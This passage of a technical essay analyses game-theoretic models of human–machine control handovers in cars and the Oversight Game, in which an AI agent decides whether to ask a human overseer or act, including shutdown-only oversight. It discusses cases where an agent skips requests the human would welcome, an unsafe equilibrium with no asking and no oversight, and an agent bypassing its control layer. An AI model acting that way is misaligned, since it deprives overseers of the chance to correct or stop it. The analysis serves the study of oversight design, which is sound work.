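This is partly plausible. An engineer who wrongly assumes a shared cost function will see the driver leave the machine in control when the model calls for an override, and may attribute this to a low $p$. But a takeover can also fail when the goals are identical, because people need time to take over. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In tests with real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles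 Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two vehicles issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds, on average, before they left the lane. Even a driver who shares the designers' goal of staying in the lane would usually take over too late.

Those figures come from takeovers that the car requested. In Flip Co-op, such takeovers always succeed, so delay undermines more of the model than just the value of $p$.

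Banik and Hovakimyan's later paper *Flip-Team* (2026) also contradicts the postulate. It keeps $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 for a human and a machine with one shared cost function, and attributes failed overrides to interface delays, arbitration mechanisms and system design. Setting $p$ to 1 is better understood as a separate assumption that overrides always work. That assumption may be reasonable for a mechanical steering wheel, but it does not follow from using two cost functions.

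### Does the agreement last?

The condition $\Delta_H=\Delta_A$ concerns future costs, which the engineer can't choose freely because the recursion determines them. Suppose the condition holds at one step. We can check whether it also holds one step earlier in a simplified model with no physical state, where each party's running cost depends only on who has control. Let $\delta_i$ be party $i$'s running cost under machine control minus its running cost under human control, and let $\Delta$ be the common value of $\Delta_H$ and $\Delta_A$.

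Who has control next depends on the size of $\Delta$. If machine control has a much lower cost, a human in control hands over and a machine in control keeps it. Before running costs, party $i$'s cost-to-go is then $v_i^{\mathrm A}+h_i+a_i$ if the human is in control and $v_i^{\mathrm A}$ if the machine is. With running costs included, the difference is $\delta_i-h_i-a_i$, because the future cost $v_i^{\mathrm A}$ cancels. The other cases work the same way.

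| Future difference | What the parties do | Party $i$'s difference one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| $-\Delta\ge h_H+a_A$ | human hands over, machine keeps control | $\delta_i-h_i-a_i$ |
| in between | whoever has control keeps it | $\delta_i+\Delta$ |
| $\Delta\ge h_H$ | human keeps control or overrides the machine | $\delta_i+h_i$ |

The condition still holds only if the entry in the last column is the same for both parties. That entry is the running-cost difference $\delta$ when nobody switches, $\delta+h$ when the human would override, and $\delta-h-a$ when the human would hand over.

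If the costs stay constant and the task passes through all three cases, the human and the machine must agree on each of $\delta$, $h$ and $a$. Each party's cost function must include the other's effort, valued as the other values it. Their costs can then differ only by a fixed amount per step that neither can influence. Such a game is effectively an identical-interest game, which the shared-cost version of Flip Co-op already solves. Only the first decision is exempt from part of this requirement, because no earlier table depends on its takeover costs, and this is why a single takeover decision allows much more disagreement.

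Adding one step to the earlier takeover game can make the condition fail. In that game, both differences were −4, and the costs-to-go under machine control were 6 for the human and 3 for the machine. A request cost the human 1, taking over cost the machine 2, and neither counted the other's effort. The added step comes first, with a running cost for each party of 4 under human control and 1 under machine control. If the human has control at that step, control will pass to the machine at the next decision, so the human expects a cost of 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 and the machine 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the machine has control, it keeps it, and the costs are 1 + 6 = 7 for the human and 1 + 3 = 4 for the machine. The differences are now −4 for the human and −5 for the machine, so the added step's table has no exact potential. If each party had counted both efforts, both differences would be −6.

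Private terms cause the same problem, because a private term in one table becomes part of the future costs in the table before it. The cost of 5 for startling the driver left the potential for that decision unchanged. But one step earlier, because a handover is coming, it raises the driver's cost-to-go under human control from 11 to 16, which changes the driver's difference from −4 to −9.

A physical state makes agreement even harder. In a one-dimensional example that Banik and Hovakimyan use for the shared-cost game, one step of human steering multiplies the tracking error by 0.91 and one step of machine steering multiplies it by 0.94. Suppose the human's final cost puts one unit more weight on the squared error than the machine's does, no matter who has control. From a current error of $x$, this adds $0.8836x^2$ to the human's future cost under machine control and $0.8281x^2$ under human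 control. The difference between the parties' costs therefore changes by about $0.056x^2$ depending on who has control. The condition fails even though the extra weight is the same in both authority states, because the choice of driver affects the error to which that weight applies.

### Potential games with many steps

The same problem arises in multi-agent learning. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) define a Markov potential game as one in which a single potential function tracks the change in each player's long-run value whenever that player changes its whole policy. They show that a game can have a potential in every state and still not be a Markov potential game.

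Their simplest example has two states. One player receives 2 per step in the first state, and the other receives 2 per step in the second. Their actions don't affect these immediate payoffs, so each state by itself is trivially a potential game. But the system changes state whenever the two actions differ, so each player can always undo the other's choice, and the overall game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) gives another counterexample, a multi-stage prisoner's dilemma that isn't a potential game even though its one-shot version is.

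Leonardos and colleagues also give two conditions under which potentials in every state are enough. The first is that the players' actions don't affect the next state. Takeover games can't meet this condition because players act in order to influence the next authority state. The second is, roughly, that no player can change its expected total of private terms by changing its own policy. The easiest way to meet it is to make each player's private term the same constant in every state, much like the fixed charge per step in the takeover game. The textbook-style account in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a looser condition, that the transitions preserve the alignment from state to state, but gives no way to test for it.

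Flip Co-op's condition is weaker than that of a Markov potential game, because potentials have to exist only for the tables that arise when both parties follow the calculated strategies from the next step on, not for every policy they might adopt. If every such table has a potential, the backward calculation gives an equilibrium of the whole task. The weaker condition doesn't provide the learning guarantee that Leonardos and colleagues prove for Markov potential games, where players who each improve their own policy by gradient steps come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$.

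### What the potential adds

Every takeover table has a pure-strategy equilibrium, even without an exact potential, as long as each party's own action has a positive cost. When the machine is in control and $p=1$, the machine stays idle and the human picks the option with the lower cost.

The result also holds for smaller $p$. The machine never gains by making a request while the human is idle, so circular incentives could arise only if the human gained by overriding alone and then gained by withdrawing once the machine joined in. The first gain requires $p\Delta_H>h_H$ and the second requires $\Delta_H<h_H$. These conditions can't both hold, because $p$ is at most 1.

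An engineer can therefore work backwards through the whole task without a potential function, but still needs a rule for choosing between two equilibria when the human has control. The choice changes the costs-to-go in every earlier table. The potential supplies the rule "hand over when $-\Delta$ exceeds $h_H+a_A$".

A similar rule works when the parties disagree about $\Delta$. When both prefer machine control, the human should request it if the probability that the machine will respond is above $h_H/(-\Delta_H)$. The machine's corresponding threshold is $a_A/(-\Delta_A)$. The handover is risk-dominant if the two thresholds add up to less than 1, which is the same as the potential's rule when $\Delta_H=\Delta_A$. In the example that failed the test, they add up to 1/4 + 2/5 = 0.65, so the parties should still hand control to the machine.

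The potential also combines two cost tables into one matrix, which makes a decision easier to read off. This saves less work than it seems to, because checking the condition requires all four cost-to-go functions, and Banik and Hovakimyan still update all four in their recursion.

### Two papers from August 2026

Banik and Hovakimyan have since published two further versions of the shared-cost model. *Flip-Team* has the same authority rules, cost tables and thresholds as Flip Co-op. It no longer refers to a unique Nash equilibrium and calls the strategies team-optimal, which is the better description. It also notes that such a team game is equivalent to a single-objective planning problem. For linear systems, it corrects the inequalities for machine control, which had the wrong sign in Flip Co-op.

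One error remains in the printed rule for when the machine is in control, which has the parties stay idle whenever $\Delta$ is below $h/p$. This threshold correctly compares idling with a lone override, but a joint handover may cost less than either. Take $h=0.35$, $a=0.2$ and $p=0.4$, from the paper's own example, and suppose that human control would save 0.6. The handover costs 0.55, so the parties should make it. But $h/p$ is 0.875, so under the rule they stay idle, which costs 0.05 more. The proof never compares the handover with idling. Allowing idling only when $\Delta$ is also at most $h+a$ would repair the rule.

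In the other paper, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, ask when a lone override can be worthwhile at all. The saving has to lie between $h/p$ and $a/(1-p)$, and such a range exists only if

$$p\ge\frac{h}{h+a}.$$

For $h=0.3$ and $a=0.2$, the threshold is 0.6. When $p$ is below it, the parties should either leave the machine in control or hand over together. If the takeover costs depend on the physical state, so does the threshold, and the paper gives upper and lower bounds for it. The paper suggests alerting the operator, or lowering the cost of switching, if the estimated $p$ is below the lower bound.

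The formula is useful to designers, but the paper redefines $p$ as the human's propensity to override, which trust and workload can affect. The cost table still assigns the human a cost of $h$ with certainty and then applies $p$, as if the human had already acted and the attempt might fail. If $p$ described whether the human acts, the human would incur $h$ only with probability $p$. An override would then be worthwhile whenever $\Delta$ exceeds $h$, rather than $h/p$.

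The estimation method has a related problem. It estimates $p$ as the share of task runs in which the human overrode a machine that had control and had made no request. This measures how often people choose to act rather than how often their attempts succeed, so an operator who sensibly leaves a good controller alone will get a low score. To estimate $p$ as *Flip-Team* defines it, engineers would also have to count failed attempts.

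Neither paper develops the potential game. *Flip-Team* lists partly misaligned objectives as a limitation that needs "different solution techniques", and *Principled Authority Switching* refers readers to Flip Co-op for costs that are not identical. An undated demonstration abstract by Banik and Hovakimyan, in *Shared Autonomy*, still presents the potential game as the extension for objectives that partly diverge.

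As a result, an apparent error in the potential-game recursion has gone uncorrected. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the authors write each cost-to-go as $x^{\mathsf T}Px$, where the matrix $P$ holds the weights. If the human steers, the next state is $\tilde Bx$, where $\tilde B$ combines the system's own dynamics with the human's steering rule. While the human keeps control, the weights should therefore follow

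$$P_k^{\mathrm H}=G^{\mathrm H}+\tilde B^{\mathsf T}P_{k+1}^{\mathrm H}\tilde B,$$

where $G^{\mathrm H}$ is the running cost. The shared-cost recursions in all three papers have this form. In the potential-game version in Flip Co-op, the printed update is only $Q_k^{\mathrm H}=G^{\mathrm H}+Q_{k+1}^{\mathrm H}$, with $Q$ in place of $P$. That would be correct for a system that never moves. The update for a human override also seems to leave out the human's takeover cost.

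The missing matrices make a large difference. In the one-dimensional example, with a running cost of 1.2, a factor of 0.91 and 30 steps of human control, the correct weight at the start is about 7.0. The printed update gives 37.2, because it charges for the initial error at every step as though steering never reduced it. Restoring $\tilde B$ and the corresponding matrix for the machine, $\tilde C$, is straightforward. The condition for an exact potential then becomes

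$$\tilde C^{\mathsf T}Q_H^{\mathrm A}\tilde C-\tilde B^{\mathsf T}Q_H^{\mathrm H}\tilde B=\tilde C^{\mathsf T}Q_A^{\mathrm A}\tilde C-\tilde B^{\mathsf T}Q_A^{\mathrm H}\tilde B$$

if it is to hold for every physical state. For a car described by its lateral position and heading, that means three equalities at each step, or 90 over a task of 30 steps.

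## Theorems on whether the machine's gain is also the human's

A potential function tracks incentives, so it can be highest at an outcome that is bad for everyone. This happened with the startled driver in the static takeover game, but only after each takeover attempt carried an extra penalty. It can also happen in more ordinary games. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the many-step game between an AI agent and a human overseer, partly addresses this problem. It gives conditions under which acting without asking never benefits the agent while harming the human.

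### Incentives and welfare

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. With cooperation first and defection second, the two payoff tables and the potential are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Phi=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

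These are payoffs, so higher is better. Both four-cell sums are −1, so this is an exact potential game. The potential is highest at mutual defection, the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

The reason is each player's private term, which is 3 if the other cooperates and −2 if the other defects. Each defection therefore takes 5 from the other player, and the potential doesn't include this loss. As Candogan and colleagues note, a potential game has the same equilibria as a team game in which every player receives $\Phi$. In that team game, mutual defection would be the best outcome for both players, but the potential alone isn't enough to distinguish the two games.

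A takeover decision can go wrong in another way. Suppose the human is driving and, as before, acting costs the human 1 and the machine 2, but machine control now saves each party 2.5 in future costs instead of 4.

| Human | Machine | Human's cost | Machine's cost | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | 10 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| idle | takes over | 10 | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| requests | idle | 11 | 7 | 18 | 1 |
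| requests | takes over | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15 | 0.5 |

The handover is an equilibrium, and both parties prefer it to staying idle. But the potential is lowest when both stay idle, because it includes the saving of 2.5 only once and both parties' efforts, which add up to 3. Each party gets the full saving and bears only its own effort, so the human gains 1.5 and the machine 0.5. In general, when neither party's cost includes the other's effort, a handover is better for both if the saving is greater than the larger of the two efforts, but it lowers the potential only if the saving is greater than their sum.

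*Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023), a study of networks of two-player games, distinguishes the outcome with the highest welfare, the equilibrium with the highest welfare and the outcome with the highest potential. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest welfare, but mutual defection is the only equilibrium and has the highest potential. In the takeover game, the handover has the highest welfare and is an equilibrium, but staying idle has the highest potential. A designer could therefore fix the takeover game with a different rule for choosing between equilibria, though the machine would need to be 80% sure of a request before taking over was worth the effort. Such a rule would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no other equilibrium to choose.

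Engineers who write every player's payoffs can avoid both problems. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) describes two ways to make the potential equal to a chosen measure of welfare. Each player's payoff can be the welfare itself, or the welfare minus what it would have been had that player taken a fixed baseline action. Any outcome with the highest welfare is then an equilibrium.

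In shared control, the designer writes only the machine's payoffs. A designer who knows the human's payoff can make it a potential for the game by giving the machine the same payoff, plus any term that depends only on the human's action. But the human may be unable to say what a good result is worth, especially if the machine is better at the task.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati designed their model, published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, partly for that situation. In one of their examples, an amateur programmer uses an advanced coding assistant. The programmer can't write the correct code but can check whether the assistant follows a rule such as "do not delete important files".

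The AI agent has a fixed policy that proposes an action at every step. A control layer on top of this policy chooses whether to play (act on the proposal) or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human's correction, which may be a safer action or a shutdown, replaces the proposed action. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

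Each party has a value $V$, its expected total reward, in which a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In a Markov potential game, each value is the potential $\Phi$ plus a private term, as in a single decision:

$$V_A=\Phi+U_A(\pi_H),\qquad V_H=\Phi+U_H(\pi_A).$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ are the policies of the agent and the human, so $U_H$ depends only on the agent's policy.

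The potential tracks only these long-run values, so the parties can conflict directly at some steps. Leonardos and colleagues give an example in which one player's gain is the other's loss in one state, but in the next state each receives what the other got, so their total rewards over the two steps are equal.

### Theorem 1

Overman and Bayati's first theorem considers an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state. In a Markov potential game, if the switch doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's either. The theorem also requires the ask-burden assumption, which says that the switch doesn't lower the human's private term. They defend this assumption by arguing that people don't benefit from extra requests if the outcomes stay the same.

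Write $\Delta$ for the value after the switch minus the value before it. The human's policy stays fixed. The proof has four steps:

1. By hypothesis, $\Delta V_A\ge 0$.
2. The agent's private term depends only on the human's policy, so it doesn't change. Therefore $\Delta\Phi=\Delta V_A\ge 0$.
3. The human's value changes by $\Delta V_H=\Delta\Phi+\Delta U_H$.
4. By the ask-burden assumption, $\Delta U_H\ge 0$. Therefore $\Delta V_H\ge 0$.

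The first three steps hold in every potential game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The welfare claim comes entirely from the fourth step. If we treat cooperating as asking and defecting as playing, defecting lowers the other player's private term by 5, which violates the analogous condition. The other player loses 4 when the defector gains 1, and loses 3 when the defector gains 2.

The takeover game satisfies the condition. If the machine tries to take over, the human's private cost falls from 10 to 8. When the human has made a request, taking over lowers the machine's cost by 0.5 and the human's by 2.5, consistent with the theorem. Yet the potential optimum is worse for both parties than the handover. Moving from the potential optimum to the handover requires both parties to change, and Theorem 1 covers only a change by the agent alone. The ask-burden assumption therefore rules out the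 first counterexample but not the second.

### What the assumptions mean for one decision

The two assumptions are easier to judge in a single decision. Suppose that a correction would be worth $g_A$ more to the agent than the proposed action, and $g_H$ more to the human. Asking costs the agent $c_A$, being asked costs the human $c_H$, and the human oversees with probability $q$. If the agent plays instead of asking, the two values change by

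$$\Delta V_A=c_A-q\,g_A,\qquad \Delta V_H=c_H-q\,g_H.$$

The four-cell test requires $g_A=g_H$, meaning that the agent and the human value a correction equally. The human's private term then changes by $c_H-c_A$, so the ask-burden assumption requires that asking burden the human at least as much as it burdens the agent.

Suppose a correction is worth 2 to both the agent and the human, and the human always oversees. If asking itself subtracts 3 from the agent's payoff but only 0.5 from the human's, the agent gains 1 by playing instead of asking, and the human loses 1.5. The game has an exact potential, but the agent skips a request the human would have welcomed. A designer who wants to discourage needless questions should therefore avoid penalizing the agent for a question by more than the question subtracts from the human's payoff.

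The opposite imbalance makes the agent ask too often. If the penalty for asking is 0 for the agent and 3 for the human, the agent gains 2 overall by asking and the human loses 1. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which covers only switches from asking to playing.

In a longer task, $g_A$ and $g_H$ include effects on later steps, and the parties have to agree whatever policies they follow later. As the takeover recursion showed, parties that agree at one step can easily disagree at an earlier one.

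### When the human can only shut the agent down

Overman and Bayati meet both conditions mainly by giving the agent and the human the same reward. They also describe a case with different rewards, which they call strict-shutdown oversight. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the system shuts down, which is worth 0 to both. Asking lowers the human's reward by $c_H$ and doesn't change the agent's. The proposed action is worth $X_A$ to the agent and $X_H$ to the human, where $X_H\ge X_A$ by assumption.

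From this they calculate that playing instead of asking changes the human's private term by

$$\Delta U_H=q\,(X_H-X_A)+c_H.$$

This is never negative, so the ask-burden assumption appears to hold, but the expression contains $q$, the probability that the human oversees, and the human's private term can't depend on the human's own policy. In a single decision, the game has an exact potential only if $X_H=X_A$. The four-cell test gives the same result, because the agent's sum is $-X_A$ and the human's is $-X_H$. When this condition holds, the rewards can differ only by the burden of being asked, so the game is very close to a team game, though not strictly one.

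The conclusion still holds, and it doesn't require a potential. By playing instead of asking, the agent gains $qX_A$ and the human gains $qX_H+c_H$, so the human's gain is at least as large if $X_H\ge X_A$. The conclusion depends entirely on this assumption, which is a strong one. It excludes the case where an action is worth 5 to the agent and −5 to the human, so that the agent prefers to play and the human would want to shut it down. Such cases are presumably the main reason to want a shutdown button.

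### Safety with a shared reward

The second theorem concerns safety and requires the human and the agent to share a reward. The human specifies which actions are unsafe, and the reward subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ whenever an unsafe action goes ahead. It also subtracts $c_{\text{ask}}$ when the agent asks and $c_{\text{over}}$ when the human oversees. It doesn't include the agent's original task. Because both parties receive the same reward, their common value is the potential, the private terms are zero, and the ask-burden assumption holds automatically.

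In the revised version, Overman and Bayati choose the joint policy with the lowest expected oversight cost among those that never allow an unsafe action. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so their value is minus the oversight cost. Neither party can therefore gain by switching to another policy that keeps the system safe. The chosen policy, called the safe minimum-oversight equilibrium, is thus an equilibrium of the game restricted to safe policies.

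To remove this restriction, the penalty has to be large enough that no unsafe policy is worthwhile. The 2025 version requires

$$\lambda>\frac{c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Its proof applies the full penalty to every unsafe policy, even if a violation is unlikely or is discounted because it comes late. The revised version adds the condition that every unsafe policy leads to a violation with probability at least $\eta$, and divides the threshold by $\eta$. This doesn't solve the problem, because the new proof still ignores the discount on late violations, and parties that can randomise can usually make the probability of a violation smaller than any given $\eta$.

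The original threshold is nevertheless correct if oversight always produces a safe action. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, letting it go ahead incurs a penalty of at least $\lambda$ from that point on. Asking and overseeing at every step instead would keep the system safe, at a total cost of at most $(c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}})/(1-\gamma)$. If $\lambda$ exceeds this bound, the best joint policy never lets the unsafe action go ahead, however late or unlikely the proposal is. For example, if asking costs 0.1, overseeing costs 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, any penalty above 15 is enough.

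### A second, unsafe equilibrium

The theorem describes the best joint policy, but the game has another equilibrium in which the agent always plays and the human always trusts. If the human never oversees, asking lowers the agent's payoff without changing the outcome, and overseeing has no effect if the agent never asks. Neither party can therefore gain by changing its policy alone, however large the penalty is. The takeover game has the same coordination problem.

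Leonardos and colleagues prove that players learning in a Markov potential game reach an equilibrium, but their result doesn't guarantee that it is the safe one. The direction that most improves a player's own value also most improves the potential, so the players together climb a single function without coordinating. But they may stop at any equilibrium, not necessarily at the highest point of the potential.

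The speed guarantee is also weak in practice. The bound on the number of steps includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is ten billion when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the players have to estimate the direction from sampled experience, the bound grows with $1/\epsilon^6$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. These are upper limits, and actual learning may be much faster.

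A large penalty makes the unsafe equilibrium easy to escape. In a single decision with a penalty of 50 and the costs above, the agent gains by asking whenever the human oversees with a probability above 0.2%, and the human gains by overseeing whenever the agent asks with a probability above 0.1%. Two learners that begin by trying all their actions will probably find the safe equilibrium. The danger is greater if the human has stopped overseeing and the agent has stopped asking, because neither then has evidence that a change would help.

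Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, set a stricter standard. They call a game between two AI agents corrigible, meaning open to human correction, only if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask the human. The shared-reward Oversight Game does not meet this standard. Their own model avoids the unsafe equilibrium by assuming that a human always responds when asked.

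In Dable-Heath and colleagues' model, the decision to ask depends on the agents' beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. The model generalises the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an AI that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let a human switch it off. Sometimes the agents become more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational, which Dable-Heath and colleagues call counterintuitive. The Oversight Game doesn't need this uncertainty, because the agent's reason to ask comes from the reward. But its theorems don't cover an agent that misjudges the human.

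### The cost to the original task

Safety can come at the expense of the task. In the third theorem, Overman and Bayati limit this loss by assuming that each correction of an unsafe action costs at most $\varepsilon$. This is the loss, measured by the original task's reward, from making the correction and then following the original policy, compared with following the original policy throughout. If the system never shuts down, the total loss is at most

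$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof adds up the loss at each step, which is zero without a correction and at most $\varepsilon$ with one. In the worst case, the human corrects the agent at every step, and the discounted sum $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots$ equals the bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $100\varepsilon$. The same argument gives a much tighter bound when corrections are rare. For example, the total loss from two corrections is at most $2\varepsilon$.

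The 2025 proof has a gap because it applies the assumption to every correction, while the assumption covers only corrections of unsafe actions. A policy that minimises oversight may also correct a safe action to steer the agent away from a region where it would need many corrections later. The theorem doesn't limit the loss from such corrections. Extending the assumption to every correction the policy makes would close the gap.

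The overseer may also be unable to check the assumption, which is a harder problem. The model is meant for people who don't know the original reward, and they can't measure $\varepsilon$ without it. An expert who could do the task alone might be able to estimate $\varepsilon$, but the amateur programmer probably couldn't.

The second and third theorems depend on the shared reward, so only Theorem 1 covers a human and an agent with different objectives.

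### How far the guarantee reaches

Theorem 1 covers a switch in one state. Overman and Bayati extend it to a series of switches from asking to playing, each of which benefits the agent. The intermediate switches don't need to benefit the agent, though. The human's gain minus the agent's gain is the total change in the human's private term, and under the ask-burden assumption no switch lowers that term. So if the whole series benefits the agent, it benefits the human at least as much.

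However, the human's policy has to stay fixed throughout. If the human starts to trust the agent while the agent starts to play, each change might be sensible given the other's old policy, but together they could let an unsafe action through. This matters for independent learning, where both change their policies at the same time.

The lack of an override is a greater limitation. When the agent plays, its action goes ahead whatever the human does. This corresponds to Flip Co-op with the machine in control and $p=0$, where a lone override always fails. Only the agent's incentive to ask then protects the human. A reliable override would protect the human directly and, as in the takeover game with $p=1$, would also guarantee an exact potential for a single decision.

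The theorems also describe only the incentives of the control layer, whose reward the designer chooses. The agent underneath keeps the policy it learned for its original task, and the theorems don't show that this policy has the human's interests as its goal. To apply the theorems, the designer has to make the control layer follow the chosen reward and prevent the agent from bypassing the layer. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that enforcing such a layer on a highly capable agent would be a significant technical challenge.

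## Error bounds when no exact potential exists

Estimated costs almost never satisfy the equalities that an exact potential requires. If they nearly satisfy them, the optimum of the potential is still close to an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain much by changing its action alone. Bounding how much the human can lose requires further assumptions.

### The distance to the nearest potential game

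Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2010), in *A projection framework for near-potential games*, gave algorithms for replacing a game with a nearby exact or weighted potential game. Their later paper *Dynamics in near-potential games* (2013) measures closeness by the maximum pairwise difference. To calculate it, take every change of action by one player and compare the change in that player's cost in the two games. The largest discrepancy is the distance. If the second game has the potential $\Phi$, the distance is

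$$\delta=\max\Big|\big[J_i(a_i',a_j)-J_i(a_i,a_j)\big]-\big[\Phi(a_i',a_j)-\Phi(a_i,a_j)\big]\Big|,$$

where the maximum covers both players and all their actions. A near-potential game is one for which some $\Phi$ makes $\delta$ small.

At the minimum of $\Phi$, neither player can lower $\Phi$ by changing only its own action, so neither can lower its own cost by more than $\delta$ this way. An action pair with this second property is called a $\delta$-equilibrium.

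Consider again the takeover game in which the machine's cost at the handover is 8:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\11&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad B'=\begin{pmatrix}7&9\\7&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The players' own cost changes around the four cells sum to 3, while the changes in any potential sum to zero. The four discrepancies must therefore add up to 3, and at least one of them is 0.75 or more. Spreading the total evenly achieves this minimum and gives the potential

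$$\hat\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}0&2.75\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its lowest entry is for both parties to stay idle, so neither can gain more than 0.75 by acting alone, and in fact neither can gain anything. The guarantee is enough to identify the equilibrium, because in each of the other three cells one party could gain at least 1.

Sometimes a party can gain the full $\delta$. The circular game with the machine costs $B''$ has no equilibrium in definite actions. Its loop sum is 8 and its distance $\delta$ is 2. The handover is one of two cells with the lowest potential, and there the machine can lower its cost by exactly 2 by going idle.

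When the human is driving, the distance is a quarter of $|\Delta_H-\Delta_A|$, the parties' disagreement about the future cost of machine control. In the two-step takeover game, $\Delta_H$ and $\Delta_A$ were −4 and −5 at the added step, so the distance is 0.25. Such errors can accumulate over steps. If an engineer works backwards, builds every table from the true costs-to-go and picks each potential optimum, neither party can gain more than the sum of the distances by changing its whole plan. Over 30 steps at 0.25 each, that bound is 7.5. In two-by-two takeovers, an engineer can avoid this error by checking the four cells to find an exact equilibrium.

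The nearest potential is also a less reliable guide to choosing between two equilibria. Suppose the machine's cost at the handover is 6.8. The handover then has a potential of −0.1, which is better than the 0 for staying idle. But the machine would have to be 91% sure of a request before taking over was worthwhile, and the two parties' thresholds add up to 1.16. Because this sum is greater than 1, staying idle is risk-dominant. In an exact potential game with two such equilibria, the one with the better potential is always risk-dominant.

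For larger tables, a computer can find the nearest potential game by convex optimisation. With ten actions per player, the unknowns are the distance and the 100 entries of the potential, and the program compares 900 pairs of cells. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in a preprint of *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, also let the program multiply each player's costs by a factor of at least 1 before measuring the distance. Without that lower limit, the program could reduce the distance by shrinking all the costs. In the takeover game with $B'$, multiplying the machine's costs by 4 reduces the distance to zero.

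The same reasoning covers estimation errors. Suppose the estimated costs have an exact potential and each estimate is within $\eta$ of the true cost. The difference between two estimated costs is then off by at most $2\eta$, so the potential optimum is a $2\eta$-equilibrium of the true game. Candogan and colleagues use payoff differences in this way to relate the approximate equilibria of two games. *On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games* (Varga, 2024) extends the idea of a distance between games to continuous joint control.

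### When the players find their own way

A designer who calculates the potential optimum gets an error of at most $\delta$, but players who adjust by trial and error may end up with a much larger error. Candogan and colleagues study players who take turns at random to improve their own payoffs. In a game with $h$ action combinations, these players eventually stay among the $\delta h$-equilibria.

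The proof uses the closed-loop test. If the players never settle, they must go around some loop in which every move benefits the player who makes it. In the nearby potential game, the moving players' payoff changes around that loop sum to zero. The loop has at most $h$ moves, and the payoff change from each move differs by at most $\delta$ between the two games. The gains in the true game therefore add up to at most $\delta h$, and because every gain is positive, no single gain can exceed $\delta h$.

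For the takeover game with $B'$, the bound $\delta h$ is 4 × 0.75 = 3. With ten actions per player it is $100\delta$, which may be too large to be useful. Its usefulness depends on how $\delta h$ compares with the stakes. In one of the paper's examples, two colleagues each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. The distance is 1 and there are nine combinations, so the players settle on a combination where neither can gain more than 9 by changing only their own action. The only such combination is for both to work, which gives them 90 each.

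Being close to a game that has only an ordinal potential gives no such protection. In another example, two players who move one at a time, each improving their own payoff, always reach the equilibrium. Changing one payoff from slightly above zero to slightly below it makes them cycle forever, and some moves in the cycle raise the mover's payoff by 2.

### Potentials for whole policies

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, apply the same measure to many-step games. They compare long-run values $V_i$ instead of single payoffs, and whole policies instead of single actions. A function $\Phi$ of the state $s$ and both policies is an $\alpha$-potential if

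$$\Big|\big[V_i(s,\pi_i',\pi_j)-V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_j)\big]-\big[\Phi(s,\pi_i',\pi_j)-\Phi(s,\pi_i,\pi_j)\big]\Big|\le\alpha$$

for every state, both players and all their policies. The game's own $\alpha$ is the smallest value that any suitable function achieves, and a Markov potential game has $\alpha=0$. Guo and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many states and actions has such a best function. Calling a game an α-potential game therefore reveals nothing until someone calculates $\alpha$. Even a constant function qualifies, with an $\alpha$ as large as the most that any player could ever gain.

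If a joint policy is within $\epsilon$ of the highest potential from every starting state, no player can gain more than $\alpha+\epsilon$ by changing its own policy. For an arbitrary $\Phi$, such a policy may not exist, because the best policy from one state may be poor from another. One exists when $\Phi$ is the long-run total of some one-step reward, because the problem is then ordinary planning by a single controller.

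Guo and colleagues use potentials of this form to estimate $\alpha$. They choose one number for each state-action pair to make the largest discrepancy as small as possible. This is a semi-infinite linear programme, with finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of policies. The result is an upper bound on $\alpha$, because a potential of some other form might fit better.

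For some games a formula is available. In a perturbed team game, each player's reward is a shared part $r$ plus a private part $\xi_i$ that is never larger than $\kappa$ in either direction. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha\le\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 2,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no player can gain more than 100 by changing policy, so the bound is uninformative.

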